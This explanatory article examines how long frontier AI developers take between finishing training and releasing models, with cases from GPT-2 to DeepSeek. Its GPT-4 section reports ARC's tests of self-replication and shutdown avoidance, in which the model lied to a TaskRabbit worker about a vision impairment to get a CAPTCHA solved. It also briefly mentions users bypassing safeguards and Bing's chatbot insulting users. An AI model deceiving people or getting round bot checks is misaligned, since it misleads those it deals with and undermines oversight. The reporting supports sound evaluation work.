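# The Time Between Finishing Training and Releasing a Frontier AI Model

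## What "finished training" means and what happens before release

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. After training ends, companies usually spend weeks or months further adjusting the model, testing it, building protections around it and preparing the computers that will run it. The release gap is the time from the end of training to general release. General release means that any member of the public, or any paying customer, in at least one country can use the model.

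Between training and release, the company can already use the model, possibly for research on the next one, while hardly anyone outside can examine it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that choices no outsider sees then help decide what reaches the public and when.

The gap between finishing training and release is hard to measure because "finished training" can refer to several different days, sometimes months apart.

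### Pretraining, post-training and checkpoints

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for any input. Training adjusts the weights. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns from billions or trillions of examples of text, images or other data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but does not yet behave like a useful assistant.

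Post-training turns the base model into something closer to a product. Developers train it further on chosen examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones. People may judge the outputs or, in mathematics and programming, software may check them automatically. Developers typically alternate between training and testing. This process has no natural end, so it stops when someone decides that the model is good enough or that time has run out.

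Throughout both stages, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at different points in training. A team can test a checkpoint, compare it with others, go back to an earlier one, or merge several into one.

Few developers publish a dated account of all this, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, has done so. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the time it took to train the institute's 32-billion-parameter model (parameters are, roughly, the weights). Pretraining took about 47 days, including two short final phases on selected data and long documents. Post-training took about nine more days. The team ran the post-training stages several times with different settings, evaluated the resulting checkpoints and lost at least a day to unstable machines. The whole process, from the start of training to the evaluation of the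 finished checkpoint, took 56 days. After releasing the model, the team let its best reinforcement learning run continue for another 21 days and published the result as Olmo 3.1.

Training could reasonably be said to have finished on day 47 or day 56, and the extra 21 days came after the release. These durations are a poor guide to frontier models, because Olmo 3 is small (Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters) and the team had already worked out its recipe on even smaller models. But the finish date is equally hard to pin down for a model of any size.

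### Five milestones

A model can pass five milestones on its way to the public: the end of pretraining, the final checkpoint, internal deployment, limited release and general release. They are usually listed in this order, though companies sometimes skip one or reach them in a different order.

The final checkpoint is the version the company ships. A gap counted from there leaves out post-training, so it can be much shorter than one counted from the end of pretraining. Any figure for a release gap is therefore ambiguous without its starting point. The seven months people usually quote for OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, run from the end of pretraining.

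Internal deployment is the use of a model for real work inside the company that made it, such as writing code or running experiments. It can begin before the final checkpoint exists. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of its Mythos model as "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". Researchers disagree about where internal deployment starts and stops. A common definition covers only systems that the developer reserves for itself. Charnock and colleagues instead count any model that does "privileged" work in the company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use it too. Internal deployment may start when employees first get access under the common definition, but under theirs it starts when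 the model takes on such tasks, which could be later.

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that some internal models are never released. Their release gap has no end date, and any average over released models excludes them.

In a limited release, only chosen customers, partners or governments get access. General release follows, and its date can differ by country and product, which is why the definition includes the words "in at least one country". For example, the web app for Claude 3 Opus reached the EU 71 days late, according to GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*. Models with downloadable weights can also have separate dates for online access and for release of the weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 over the internet on the day it announced the model, and published the weights eleven days later. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) therefore recommends recording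 separate dates for announcement, online access, availability of the weights and actual use by particular groups. By the definition above, Kimi K3's general release was the day of online access.

News reports can blur these milestones. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on slowing down AI development. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported a delay to training, while Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported a pause in general release. A pause after training lengthens the gap between finishing training and release, but a delay before training ends pushes back every later date and may leave the gap unchanged.

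### The work that fills the gap

If the count starts at the end of pretraining, post-training comes first. Evaluation follows or overlaps with it, and measures what the model can do and how it tends to behave. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), every frontier model that the company plans to release goes through automated evaluations for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Each evaluation has a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a dangerous level. If the results leave doubt, OpenAI can order what it calls "deep dives", which can include tests by human experts, assessments by outside organisations and experiments in a biology laboratory. These are much slower than automated tests. The evaluations may also require first training a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, since refusals would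 hide what it can do.

Red teaming differs in that testers deliberately try to make the model behave harmfully or to get round its safeguards. Outside testers may do both kinds of work. OpenAI reported in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it gives some of them early checkpoints before release. It has given biosecurity and cybersecurity testers models with and without safeguards, so that they could assess the underlying capability as well as the protection.

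Safeguards are measures that limit misuse or unwanted actions. They include training the model to refuse certain requests, classifiers that block dangerous ones, monitoring of users, and restrictions on who gets access. Under its procedure, OpenAI lists the ways severe harm could occur, matches each to a safeguard, and decides how to measure the safeguard's effectiveness and how effective it must be. This can be a large job for the first model that crosses a danger threshold but may be a small one for the next, because the company expects to reuse many safeguards and to need few new ones for most releases.

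The company must also make the model cheap enough to run for customers. One common method is distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. A researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to keep their largest base models to themselves, partly because selling access to them would be uneconomical, and to distil them into cheaper models for customers. If that happens, the public gets a different model from the one that finished pretraining, and it is unclear whether to measure the time to release from the end of the larger model's training or the smaller one's.

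Before release, a company has to buy or rent chips to run the model, or take them away from research. Moonshot recommends a linked system of at least 64 AI accelerators to run Kimi K3, and serving millions of users takes many times that capacity. Engineers also have to connect the model to a chat interface, web search, content filters and the other parts of a working product.

The last steps are the system card and the launch decision. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, usually published on release day. At OpenAI, staff put the test results into a Capabilities Report and the planned protections into a Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior staff, reviews both reports. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones or different release conditions. The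 company's leadership then makes the final decision. The later OpenAI *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers approval of continued development and internal use, so a model may go through more than one such decision before the public hears of it.

### Which steps can run side by side

Much of this work can overlap. OpenAI starts on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for the formal finding. Engineers know the model's size and design long before post-training ends, so they can prepare early to serve it. Staff can draft the system card as results come in.

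Testing can also overlap with training. From early March until late June 2024, red teamers had access to snapshots of GPT-4o from different stages of training and safeguard development. OpenAI launched the model on 13 May, so by these dates testing began before the model was finished and continued for weeks after launch. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which miclchen compiled with an AI model's help and spot-checked, reproduces the system card passage that gives the testing dates.

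Early testing saves time, but according to the compilation, a checkpoint given to testers can differ meaningfully from the model that the public gets, and later post-training can add abilities or weaken a refusal. A careful company will therefore repeat at least some tests on the final checkpoint. It has to wait for those results if it wants to base the launch decision on them.

### A simple accounting

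A formula helps to show which of these steps determine the length of the gap. It is a simplification offered here for that purpose, and does not come from any company or study:

**gap from the end of pretraining = P + max(E, S, V) + D**

All the quantities are in days:

- P is post-training.
- E is evaluation, including red teaming.
- S is building and checking safeguards.
- V is preparation for serving the model.
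- D is the launch decision and any wait between the decision and the launch.

The formula assumes that evaluation, safeguards and serving work all begin when post-training ends and run in parallel. "Max" takes the longest of the three durations, because the developer can't make the launch decision until all three are finished.

With invented values of P = 30, E = 21, S = 35, V = 28 and D = 7, the gap is 30 + 35 + 7 = 72 days. It is 42 days if counted from the final checkpoint.

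If the company halves its evaluation time, the gap is still 72 days, because the safeguard work takes longest and the release has to wait for it. Halving the safeguard work from 35 days to 17.5 would save only seven days, because preparation for serving, at 28 days, would then take longest. Halving post-training would save the full 15 days, since nothing else in the formula runs in parallel with it.

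In real projects, steps can overlap and tests can fail. If safeguard work starts ten days before post-training ends, only 25 days of it remain afterwards. The serving work then finishes last, and the gap falls to 65 days. If the 21-day evaluation uncovers a serious fault and the company spends ten more days on post-training, the testers may have to repeat the whole evaluation. That path takes 21 + 10 + 21 = 52 days and lengthens the gap to 89 days, even if none of the safeguard or serving work has to start again. Halving both rounds of evaluation would bring the gap back to 72 days. Whether faster testing shortens the gap therefore depends on how often models fail, which companies seldom publish.

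D is the loosest term. It can cover a few days of meetings or a long wait for reasons unrelated to unfinished work, such as the timing of a rival's launch.

### Why outsiders rarely know the dates

The dates needed to apply the formula to a real model mostly never become public. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a large database of AI models, ran into this problem when it studied how long AI chips stay in use for frontier training. It noted that developers often announce a model only "weeks or months" after they finish training it. Epoch didn't have the dates when training ended, so it used publication dates instead and could give only an upper limit for the time between a chip's release and its last frontier training run.

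The same gap in the evidence affects other work. When Epoch AI estimated that the training time of frontier language models had grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, it had duration estimates for only 38 models and again placed them by publication date. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* explains that some of its figures rest on partial information or leaks, and that a developer may disclose only that training took "months", which is of little use to an outsider trying to calculate the time between two dates.

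Companies have commercial reasons for keeping quiet. Charnock and colleagues point out that details about internal models could alert competitors to a new pretraining run well before release. They suggest telling auditors and regulators first and the public after a short delay. Outside testers often know when they received a checkpoint, but OpenAI's testers sign confidentiality agreements, and the company reviews what they publish. The contract excerpts it has published treat unreleased versions and snapshots of a model as confidential. Under that wording, an early checkpoint could stay confidential even after the finished model is released.

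The date of general release is almost always public. For some models, so is the start of the testing window, the period before release when a tester has access to the model. Testers normally receive a model that has already had some post-training, so the time from the start of the window to release is a minimum for the gap between the end of pretraining and release. The gap between the final checkpoint and release may be shorter than that, because testers may have started on an earlier checkpoint.

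## 2019 to 2023: GPT-2, GPT-4 and models held for months

### GPT-2's staged release

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. It had trained the model in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, but released only the smallest. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the uses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated abuse, spam and phishing.

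At that point OpenAI had no schedule for releasing the rest. It called the decision an experiment and promised to discuss it again in six months. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI switched in May to what it called a "staged release" of larger and larger versions. It released the 355-million-parameter model that month and the 774-million one in August. The full model followed on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). That was 264 days after the announcement. The gap between finishing training and release was longer, because OpenAI had finished training the model before announcing it.

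OpenAI spent the time studying the risks. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company monitored online forums for signs of misuse and gave four research institutions access to the larger models. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people rated the credibility of the full GPT-2 model's text at 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the next largest model. A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company thought was too low to rely on detection alone.

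In November OpenAI concluded that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but admitted that it couldn't know of every threat. This is weak evidence about whether the delay was necessary, because the public had only the smaller models. The lack of misuse could mean that the full model was harmless or that holding it back had worked. The delay was also becoming less effective. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and other developers released larger models before November. OpenAI kept to its plan anyway, partly to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

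Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the initial reaction to the decision among academics who work on language as largely negative. Some thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity.

### Gopher and the first Claude

DeepMind published its paper on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, about a year after training the model. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, date the training to November and December 2020, and their paper came out in December 2021. They intended the model for research inside DeepMind and wrote, "We will not make this model available publicly," so there is no release date to measure the gap to. Outsiders who read the paper learned what a leading laboratory could do a year earlier.

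Anthropic says it delayed the release of its first Claude model for safety reasons. In *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023, the company wrote that it trained the first version in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research rather than release it. It began deploying Claude once the gap between the model and the best public systems had narrowed. Claude launched on 14 March 2023, the same day as GPT-4.

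The starting date is uncertain. Perrigo wrote in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 TIME profile, that the company finished training Claude in the summer of 2022. The spring and summer dates may refer to different checkpoints. The delay was roughly nine to twelve months counting from spring, or between six and a half and nine and a half months counting from summer.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has since explained the decision in more detail in a podcast interview, which NDTV reported in February 2026. He said the company feared that a release would start an arms race and leave too little time to build such systems safely. He thought waiting had probably given the world "a few months" more and lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI.

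That explanation fits the months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By Amodei's account, the race had begun once ChatGPT was out, so Anthropic no longer had this reason to wait, yet it took another three and a half months to launch Claude. Ordinary preparation may account for much of that delay. *Introducing Claude* (2023) describes months of testing with partners such as Notion and Quora, and a spokesperson told TechCrunch, in comments reproduced by Slashdot, that the company had spent several months building the infrastructure to serve its models. Organisations still had to request access in March, so by a strict definition this was a limited release.

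### When GPT-4 finished training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* states that the model finished training in August 2022. OpenAI released it to the public on 14 March 2023, between 195 and 225 days later, depending on the day in August when training ended. The familiar figure of seven months comes from these dates.

OpenAI itself has given two other figures. Its launch post said that it had spent "6 months iteratively aligning GPT‑4", a sentence that Simon Willison's Weblog (2023) quotes in an entry dated launch day. In the first version of the system card, however, OpenAI wrote that it had spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration. A later revision has "six months" instead, with a footnote explaining that some safety work, such as testing earlier checkpoints, began before that.

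Neither figure matches August exactly. Six months before the launch was mid-September 2022, and eight months before was mid-July. Based on the footnote, six months may cover the main effort to improve the model's behaviour, while eight may also include tests on checkpoints from before training ended. Or someone may have counted the eight calendar months from August to March, inclusive. OpenAI doesn't explain the change in the revised card.

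"Finished training" almost certainly means the end of pretraining, because OpenAI kept changing the model's weights afterwards. The clearest evidence is OpenAI's statement that, to make GPT-4 more accurate, it used post-training data that included ChatGPT answers users had flagged as false. ChatGPT had no public users until 30 November, so that part of the training can't have taken place in August.

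OpenAI's wording elsewhere supports the same reading. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses "training" for one very large run whose final error OpenAI predicted from much smaller models, which describes pretraining. But in the system card, OpenAI describes GPT models as trained in two stages, the second of which is fine-tuning (further training on chosen data, a part of post-training). Read literally, that would mean GPT-4 hadn't finished training in August.

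The date of GPT-4's final checkpoint is unknown. OpenAI ran its internal adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March 2023, after testing several similar versions in the run-up. The launch version therefore existed at least four days before release. The gap between the final checkpoint and release might have been only days or weeks.

### What OpenAI did in those months

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022 and engaged more than 50, in fields including cybersecurity, biological risk, disinformation, law and education. They first tested the areas where they guessed the worst risks lay, then tested again as OpenAI added protections. Some outside testers later contrasted this long programme with the far shorter time they had to test o3 in 2025.

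OpenAI notes that the experts found the base model, which had only been pretrained, hard to use to elicit the behaviour they were looking for. They worked mainly with "GPT-4-early", a version with enough post-training to follow instructions but few safety measures, and later with precursors of the launch version. Some post-training therefore had to come before most of the red teaming.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers, acquire money and other resources, and avoid being shut down. ARC gave the model a simple program that let it run code and delegate tasks to copies of itself. In one test, the model asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at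 replicating on their own. But it couldn't fine-tune the model and never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI conceded that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning to judge the launch model reliably. This important testing was still incomplete when OpenAI released GPT-4, seven months after finishing training.

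Post-training began with example answers and went on to reinforcement learning. People ranked several of GPT-4's answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, which supplied the rewards by predicting which answers people would prefer. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), left GPT-4 too compliant with some harmful requests and too cautious about some harmless ones. OpenAI therefore added another reward signal by giving a copy of GPT-4 a written rubric for sorting answers into types, such as a proper refusal, an evasive refusal, disallowed content or a safe reply. OpenAI then rewarded the model for refusing prompts known to be harmful and answering prompts known to be safe.

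OpenAI also had GPT-4 correct false statements in the model's answers. GPT-4 listed the invented claims in an answer, rewrote the answer without them and checked the result, repeating these steps up to five times. The company trained the reward model on the resulting pairs of worse and better answers.

OpenAI used the experts' findings in this process. After the chemistry tests, for instance, it collected extra data to teach the model to refuse requests for help making dangerous chemicals. It also trained new classifiers to detect misuse by customers. OpenAI says its own staff were meanwhile using GPT-4 for customer support, sales, content moderation and programming, but does not say when this began.

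### What the measured gains show

At launch, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for disallowed content. It followed OpenAI's policies 29% more often on sensitive requests, such as those about medical advice or self-harm. It also scored 40% higher on the company's internal tests of factual accuracy. This result is sometimes shortened to "40% more likely to be factual", but the tests used questions designed to make the model give wrong answers, so the figure is weak evidence of its accuracy in everyday use.

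All three figures compare GPT-4 with a different, weaker model, so they can't separate the effects of the seven months of work after August from those of better pretraining. Comparing versions of GPT-4 comes closer to isolating that work. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, OpenAI reports that its measures against false statements raised accuracy from 30% for an earlier version to about 60%. The base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on this test.

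On multiple-choice questions from school and professional exams, by contrast, the base model and the post-trained model did almost equally well on average, and OpenAI attributes the exam results mainly to pretraining. By August 2022, the model could probably already do much of what astonished people in March 2023, such as score in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam. The later work mostly affected how reliably and safely people could use that ability.

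### The forecasters' advice

OpenAI also worried that the launch could lead to a race with other companies, which would lower safety standards and speed up AI development. It called this "acceleration risk". It recruited forecasters with strong records in prediction competitions and asked them how the timing, publicity and commercial terms of the launch would affect it. They predicted that delaying GPT-4 "by a further six months" would reduce the risk, as would launching it more quietly than GPT-3.

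Readers of the system card in March 2023 disagreed about whether this advice had changed anything. In critics' view, OpenAI had accurately described the danger of a race and then launched anyway. OpenAI did address the advice on publicity, saying it had learned from recent launches that keeping quiet has limited effect when a model offers striking new abilities that anyone can use. It did not explain why it had not waited another six months.

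OpenAI did name acceleration risk as one of its reasons for spending six months (eight, in the first version) on safety work before the launch. But that doesn't show that the company waited longer than the work required, since it could have given the same reason if the work had taken twelve months.

The dispute depends on when the forecasters gave their advice, which OpenAI hasn't published. If it was in early 2023, with a March launch already planned, OpenAI evidently rejected the delay, since following it would have meant launching around September. If it was in the autumn of 2022, when the plan may have been to launch earlier, OpenAI could have followed part of the advice. Nothing in the card shows that it did, so it is safer to assume that the forecast had little or no effect on the launch date.

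### Five weeks earlier, in Bing

Some members of the public were using GPT-4 before OpenAI launched it on 14 March. On 7 February Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, opened a preview of a new chatbot in its Bing search engine and began admitting people from a waiting list. On the day of the launch, Microsoft confirmed that the chatbot had been running on a version of GPT-4 adapted for search. The preview counts as a limited release because of the waiting list, though it was a large one. The gap between the end of pretraining and the Bing preview was between 160 and 190 days.

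Early in the preview, users published conversations in which the chatbot argued with or insulted them. It told one person, "You have not been a good user." Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations.

OpenAI staggered its own launch too. ChatGPT Plus subscribers got access on 14 March, with a cap on use, which makes that the date of general release. Developers who wanted to build on the model had to join a waiting list, and only one partner got access to its ability to interpret images.

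### A safety hold or an unfinished product?

OpenAI may have had a product ready to sell and held it back for safety during those seven months, or it may have needed the time to turn the pretrained model into something people could use.

Most of the evidence favours the second reading. The base model needed careful prompting even to respond to a question with an answer. OpenAI was still using data from ChatGPT's users to improve GPT-4 after November, and the trouble with Bing suggests that at least one version wasn't ready in February. Microsoft had adapted that version itself, though, so OpenAI's own may have been in a different state. Computing capacity may also have mattered, since OpenAI expected to be "severely capacity constrained" even after launching to paying subscribers only.

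Yet OpenAI probably could have released GPT-4 sooner. It launched ChatGPT in November 2022 on a weaker model whose safeguards users quickly learned to bypass, and it could presumably have brought GPT-4 to a similar standard by then. OpenAI used the extra months to reach a higher standard, and says that concern about a race was one reason it took them. It has not published enough to tell how many of the seven months were voluntary in this sense.

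The two readings are also hard to separate because much of the work served both purposes. The same reinforcement learning taught GPT-4 to refuse dangerous requests and to give answers that customers preferred. A clear case of a safety hold would require a version that the company considered ready but kept back. OpenAI had one with GPT-2, and Anthropic says it had one with Claude in 2022. No such version of GPT-4 is publicly known.

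## 2024 and early 2025: some models held for months, others released quickly

In the two years after GPT-4's launch, companies released some models within weeks of finishing training and others about half a year later. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, seems to have released V3 less than two months after training it, while OpenAI took five to six months to release GPT-4.5. For most other well-known models of the period, the public dates are for other events, such as a research result, an announcement or a tester's first day of access, so they give only rough limits on the time between training and release.

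### o1: ten months from a research result

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Before the dismissal, several researchers had written to the board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity, according to Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023). The discovery was linked to a project called Q*. Fortune (2023) wrote that Q* could reportedly pass basic mathematical tests, which suggested an ability to reason.

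Q* reportedly became "Strawberry" in July 2024, and OpenAI launched a preview of it that September as o1-preview, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI Project Strawberry*. Metz (2024) reported the release on 12 September, 294 days after the Reuters story.

Those ten months are not a release gap, because there is no evidence that OpenAI had a finished model in November 2023. o1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Amodei's January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* explains that companies make such models by adding a stage of reinforcement learning to an ordinary pretrained model. OpenAI still had much of this work to do. TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI’s quest to make AI do anything for you* reports that after the advances of 2023, OpenAI set up a team under the researcher Daniel Selsam to develop the approach, and that the team's work contributed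 to o1.

OpenAI may have used some version of o1 internally before releasing it in September 2024. OODA Loop's *OpenAI plans to release its next big AI model by December* (2024) quotes an article in The Verge, which mentions earlier reports that o1 was producing training data for a larger model called Orion. Orion reportedly finished training that same September. If both reports are right, o1 or a precursor was probably producing this data before the release, though it is unclear for how long.

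The final checkpoint of o1-preview may have been new at launch. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own, received the model only nine days before its release, according to miclchen. OpenAI also launched it without web browsing or file uploads, according to Metz. If OpenAI had had a finished product for months, it would probably have had time to add these features.

### o3: results first, access later

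OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, so the public knew some of its test results about four months before they could use it. *The Game Board has been Flipped* (Lintz, 2025), a forum post from 28 January, discussed o3's score of 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

A working version of o3 must have existed by the announcement, so at least four months passed between that version and general release. However, OpenAI could have kept training the model after December, so the released version may not be the one that earned the early scores, and its final checkpoint could have been finished much closer to release.

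Whether outsiders notice a delay depends heavily on what the developer makes public. If OpenAI had kept o3 secret until April, they would have had no reason to think the company had waited to release it.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o

GPT-4.5 had the clearest long gap of the period, although the starting date comes from a single anonymous source. That source told The Verge that OpenAI's researchers held a happy hour in September 2024 to celebrate finishing Orion's training. Fortune (2025) identifies Orion as GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released on 27 February 2025. The gap was between 150 and 179 days, depending on the date of the happy hour. The happy hour probably marked the end of pretraining, since companies usually continue post-training until much closer to release.

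The Verge had expected a launch by December. Altman dismissed the report as "fake news", according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman says reports of OpenAI's next frontier model are fake news*. The model and its code name were real, but OpenAI did not launch it by December. Either The Verge had the date wrong or OpenAI changed its plans.

The cost of running GPT-4.5 may have contributed to the wait. Fortune reported that OpenAI charged between 15 and 30 times as much for it as for GPT-4o, and had not decided whether to keep offering it to developers long term. On release day, OpenAI's technical paper included the sentence "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model", which the company deleted a few hours later. By then OpenAI had released o1-preview and announced o3, so GPT-4.5 may have lost some of its lead before its release.

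GPT-4o, released on 13 May 2024, is a rare case where the time between the end of training and release has an upper limit. As described earlier, its red teaming ran from early March to late June. If the first snapshots given to testers were taken before training ended, the launch version was at most about ten weeks old at release.

The testing after GPT-4o's launch looks less odd because at least some of it could still affect audio output, which the public did not yet have. On 7 June, OpenAI was still red-teaming the model and working on safeguards for its audio abilities, according to its *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024). It planned to limit the model to a few preset voices when it released audio output generally.

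### Claude 3.5 Sonnet: two months or nine?

The training date for Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes from one remark in an essay by Amodei: "Sonnet's training was conducted 9-12 months ago". Willison dates the essay to 29 January 2025, which puts the training between late January and late April 2024.

The difficulty is that Anthropic released two versions under the same name, one in June 2024 and an improved one in October. They came out about seven and three months before the essay. Subtracting those figures from the age of the training gives four possible gaps:

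| Version | Months from release to essay | Gap if training ended 9 months before the essay | Gap if training ended 12 months before |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 7 | 2 months | 5 months |
| October 2024 | 3 | 6 months | 9 months |

The full range is two to nine months, but Amodei more likely meant the June version. Elsewhere in the essay, he writes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after the original GPT-4, which launched in March 2023, so he must have meant June 2024 there. This isn't conclusive, because he also describes Sonnet as still ahead of DeepSeek's model in many tests, and that comparison may involve the October version.

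"9-12 months ago" is also ambiguous. Amodei may have been deliberately vague about when training ended, in which case the June version waited two to five months for release. Or he may have meant that training began twelve months before the essay and ended nine months before it, which would make the gap about two months.

He also doesn't specify whether "training" includes post-training. If he meant only pretraining, the June version came out two to five months after pretraining ended, compared with seven months for GPT-4. If he meant all of the training, the gap from the end of pretraining was longer than two to five months, and the comparison with GPT-4 is less clear. Anthropic could have made the October version by giving the same pretrained model more post-training, in which case its gap of six to nine months would include the time spent improving it.

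### Claude 3.7 Sonnet: a hold of days

In mid-February 2025, a few days before the planned release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons, according to Bloomberg Businessweek.

Anthropic's policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels. A level 2 model might give some information about making such weapons, but nothing reliably useful beyond what a search engine could find. A level 3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make or use one. Anthropic had prepared to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a level 2 model. If it was at level 3, the company had to add stronger safeguards first, or take interim measures such as weakening the model or not releasing it.

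The staff who test for such dangers were at a security conference in Santa Cruz. They set up in a hotel room with outside biosecurity experts and offered to finish the tests in 72 hours without sleep to keep the launch on schedule. Amodei refused and told them, "If you do that, you will not do a good job". They took almost a week and concluded that the model was below level 3. Anthropic released it "a little later than expected".

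This is a clearer safety hold than GPT-4's, because Anthropic was about to ship a version and held it back to answer a question about risk. The warning came in mid-February and the release followed before the end of the month, so the delay lasted no more than about two weeks. Amodei still called it "painful" because of the competition. In 2022, Anthropic had held its first Claude model for months, but at that time it had no such product on the market and ChatGPT did not exist.

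The episode shows that a safety concern can arise after most of the preparation is over, when every extra day of testing can delay the launch by a day. The whole gap can't be calculated because the date when Claude 3.7 Sonnet finished training is unknown.

### Voice Engine: one model with several release dates

Voice Engine is an OpenAI speech model that can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI first developed it in late 2022, tested a prototype internally, and began demonstrating it to policymakers in the summer of 2023. In September OpenAI began using the model for ChatGPT's spoken replies, and in November it offered developers a text-to-speech service with six preset voices, made from recordings of professional actors.

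OpenAI began privately testing the ability to copy other voices with a few partners in late 2023 and announced the tests in March 2024 in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (OpenAI, 2024). Citing the risk of impersonation, particularly in an election year, it chose to "preview but not widely release" the technology. OpenAI gave more customers access in December 2025 but still limited custom voices to "eligible customers" (Salama, *Updates for developers building with voice*, 2025). Its documentation included the same limit on voices made from recordings in October 2026.

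The public could therefore hear Voice Engine in ChatGPT between eight and twelve months after OpenAI first developed it. Nearly four years later, OpenAI had still not generally released the model's ability to copy a voice from a recording, even though it had built newer speech models in the meantime. This was a long and fairly clear safety hold, but it applied to one ability of a small, specialised model, so it is weak evidence of how long companies hold general-purpose models such as GPT-4o.

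### DeepSeek: weeks

Amodei also writes that DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December 2024 and released it about a month before his essay, which means around the end of December. The gap was therefore between a few days and two months. His dates are weaker evidence than DeepSeek's own would be, because he runs a competing company and is giving his best understanding from the outside.

About a week before the essay, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model it made by applying reinforcement learning to V3. The release came less than twelve weeks after V3's pretraining ended, and possibly only days after R1's own final checkpoint.

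The end of pretraining is a less useful starting point for reasoning models, because a company can build several of them, months apart, on the same pretrained model. Each later model then has a longer gap between the end of pretraining and release, even if the company releases it the day it is ready.

### Was the gap getting longer?

In his January 2025 post, Lintz predicted that outsiders would see less and less of what AI companies were making. He expected companies to earn more by using their best models themselves, to reserve scarce chips for research, and to become more secretive as competition grew. He called this speculative, but later referred to "the trend toward long periods of internal-only deployment" as if it had already begun.

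A commenter questioned this and thought the trend so far was "neutral or towards shorter" periods of internal use, citing GPT-4's seven months and the uncertain figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Three months after Lintz's post, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, took up the same subject. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, concluded that companies "already sometimes deploy frontier AI systems internally for long periods" before releasing them. They acknowledged that their evidence was limited, and it consists of four cases:

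- **GPT-4.** Stix and colleagues write that OpenAI had the model internally for six months. OpenAI's six months refers to safety work, though its staff did use GPT-4 before the launch.
- **Voice Engine.** They describe the model as finished in late 2022 and publicly available in early 2024. OpenAI says only that it "first developed" the model in late 2022, and what it announced in early 2024 was a preview for a few partners.
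- **TestGen-LLM.** Meta used this tool internally to improve software tests for Instagram and Facebook. It was a tool for Meta's own engineers, so its internal use doesn't show that Meta was holding back a frontier model.
- **An early Anthropic model.** An employee said that the company had a model "as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022", six months before ChatGPT came out. This is the strongest case, and it fits Anthropic's own account of holding back the first Claude.

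The GPT-4 and Anthropic cases support the word "sometimes", but they can't show that the periods were getting longer, because both date from 2022 and early 2023. Stix and colleagues therefore overstate their evidence when they introduce it as a sign that a trend towards internal deployment "has already started taking root".

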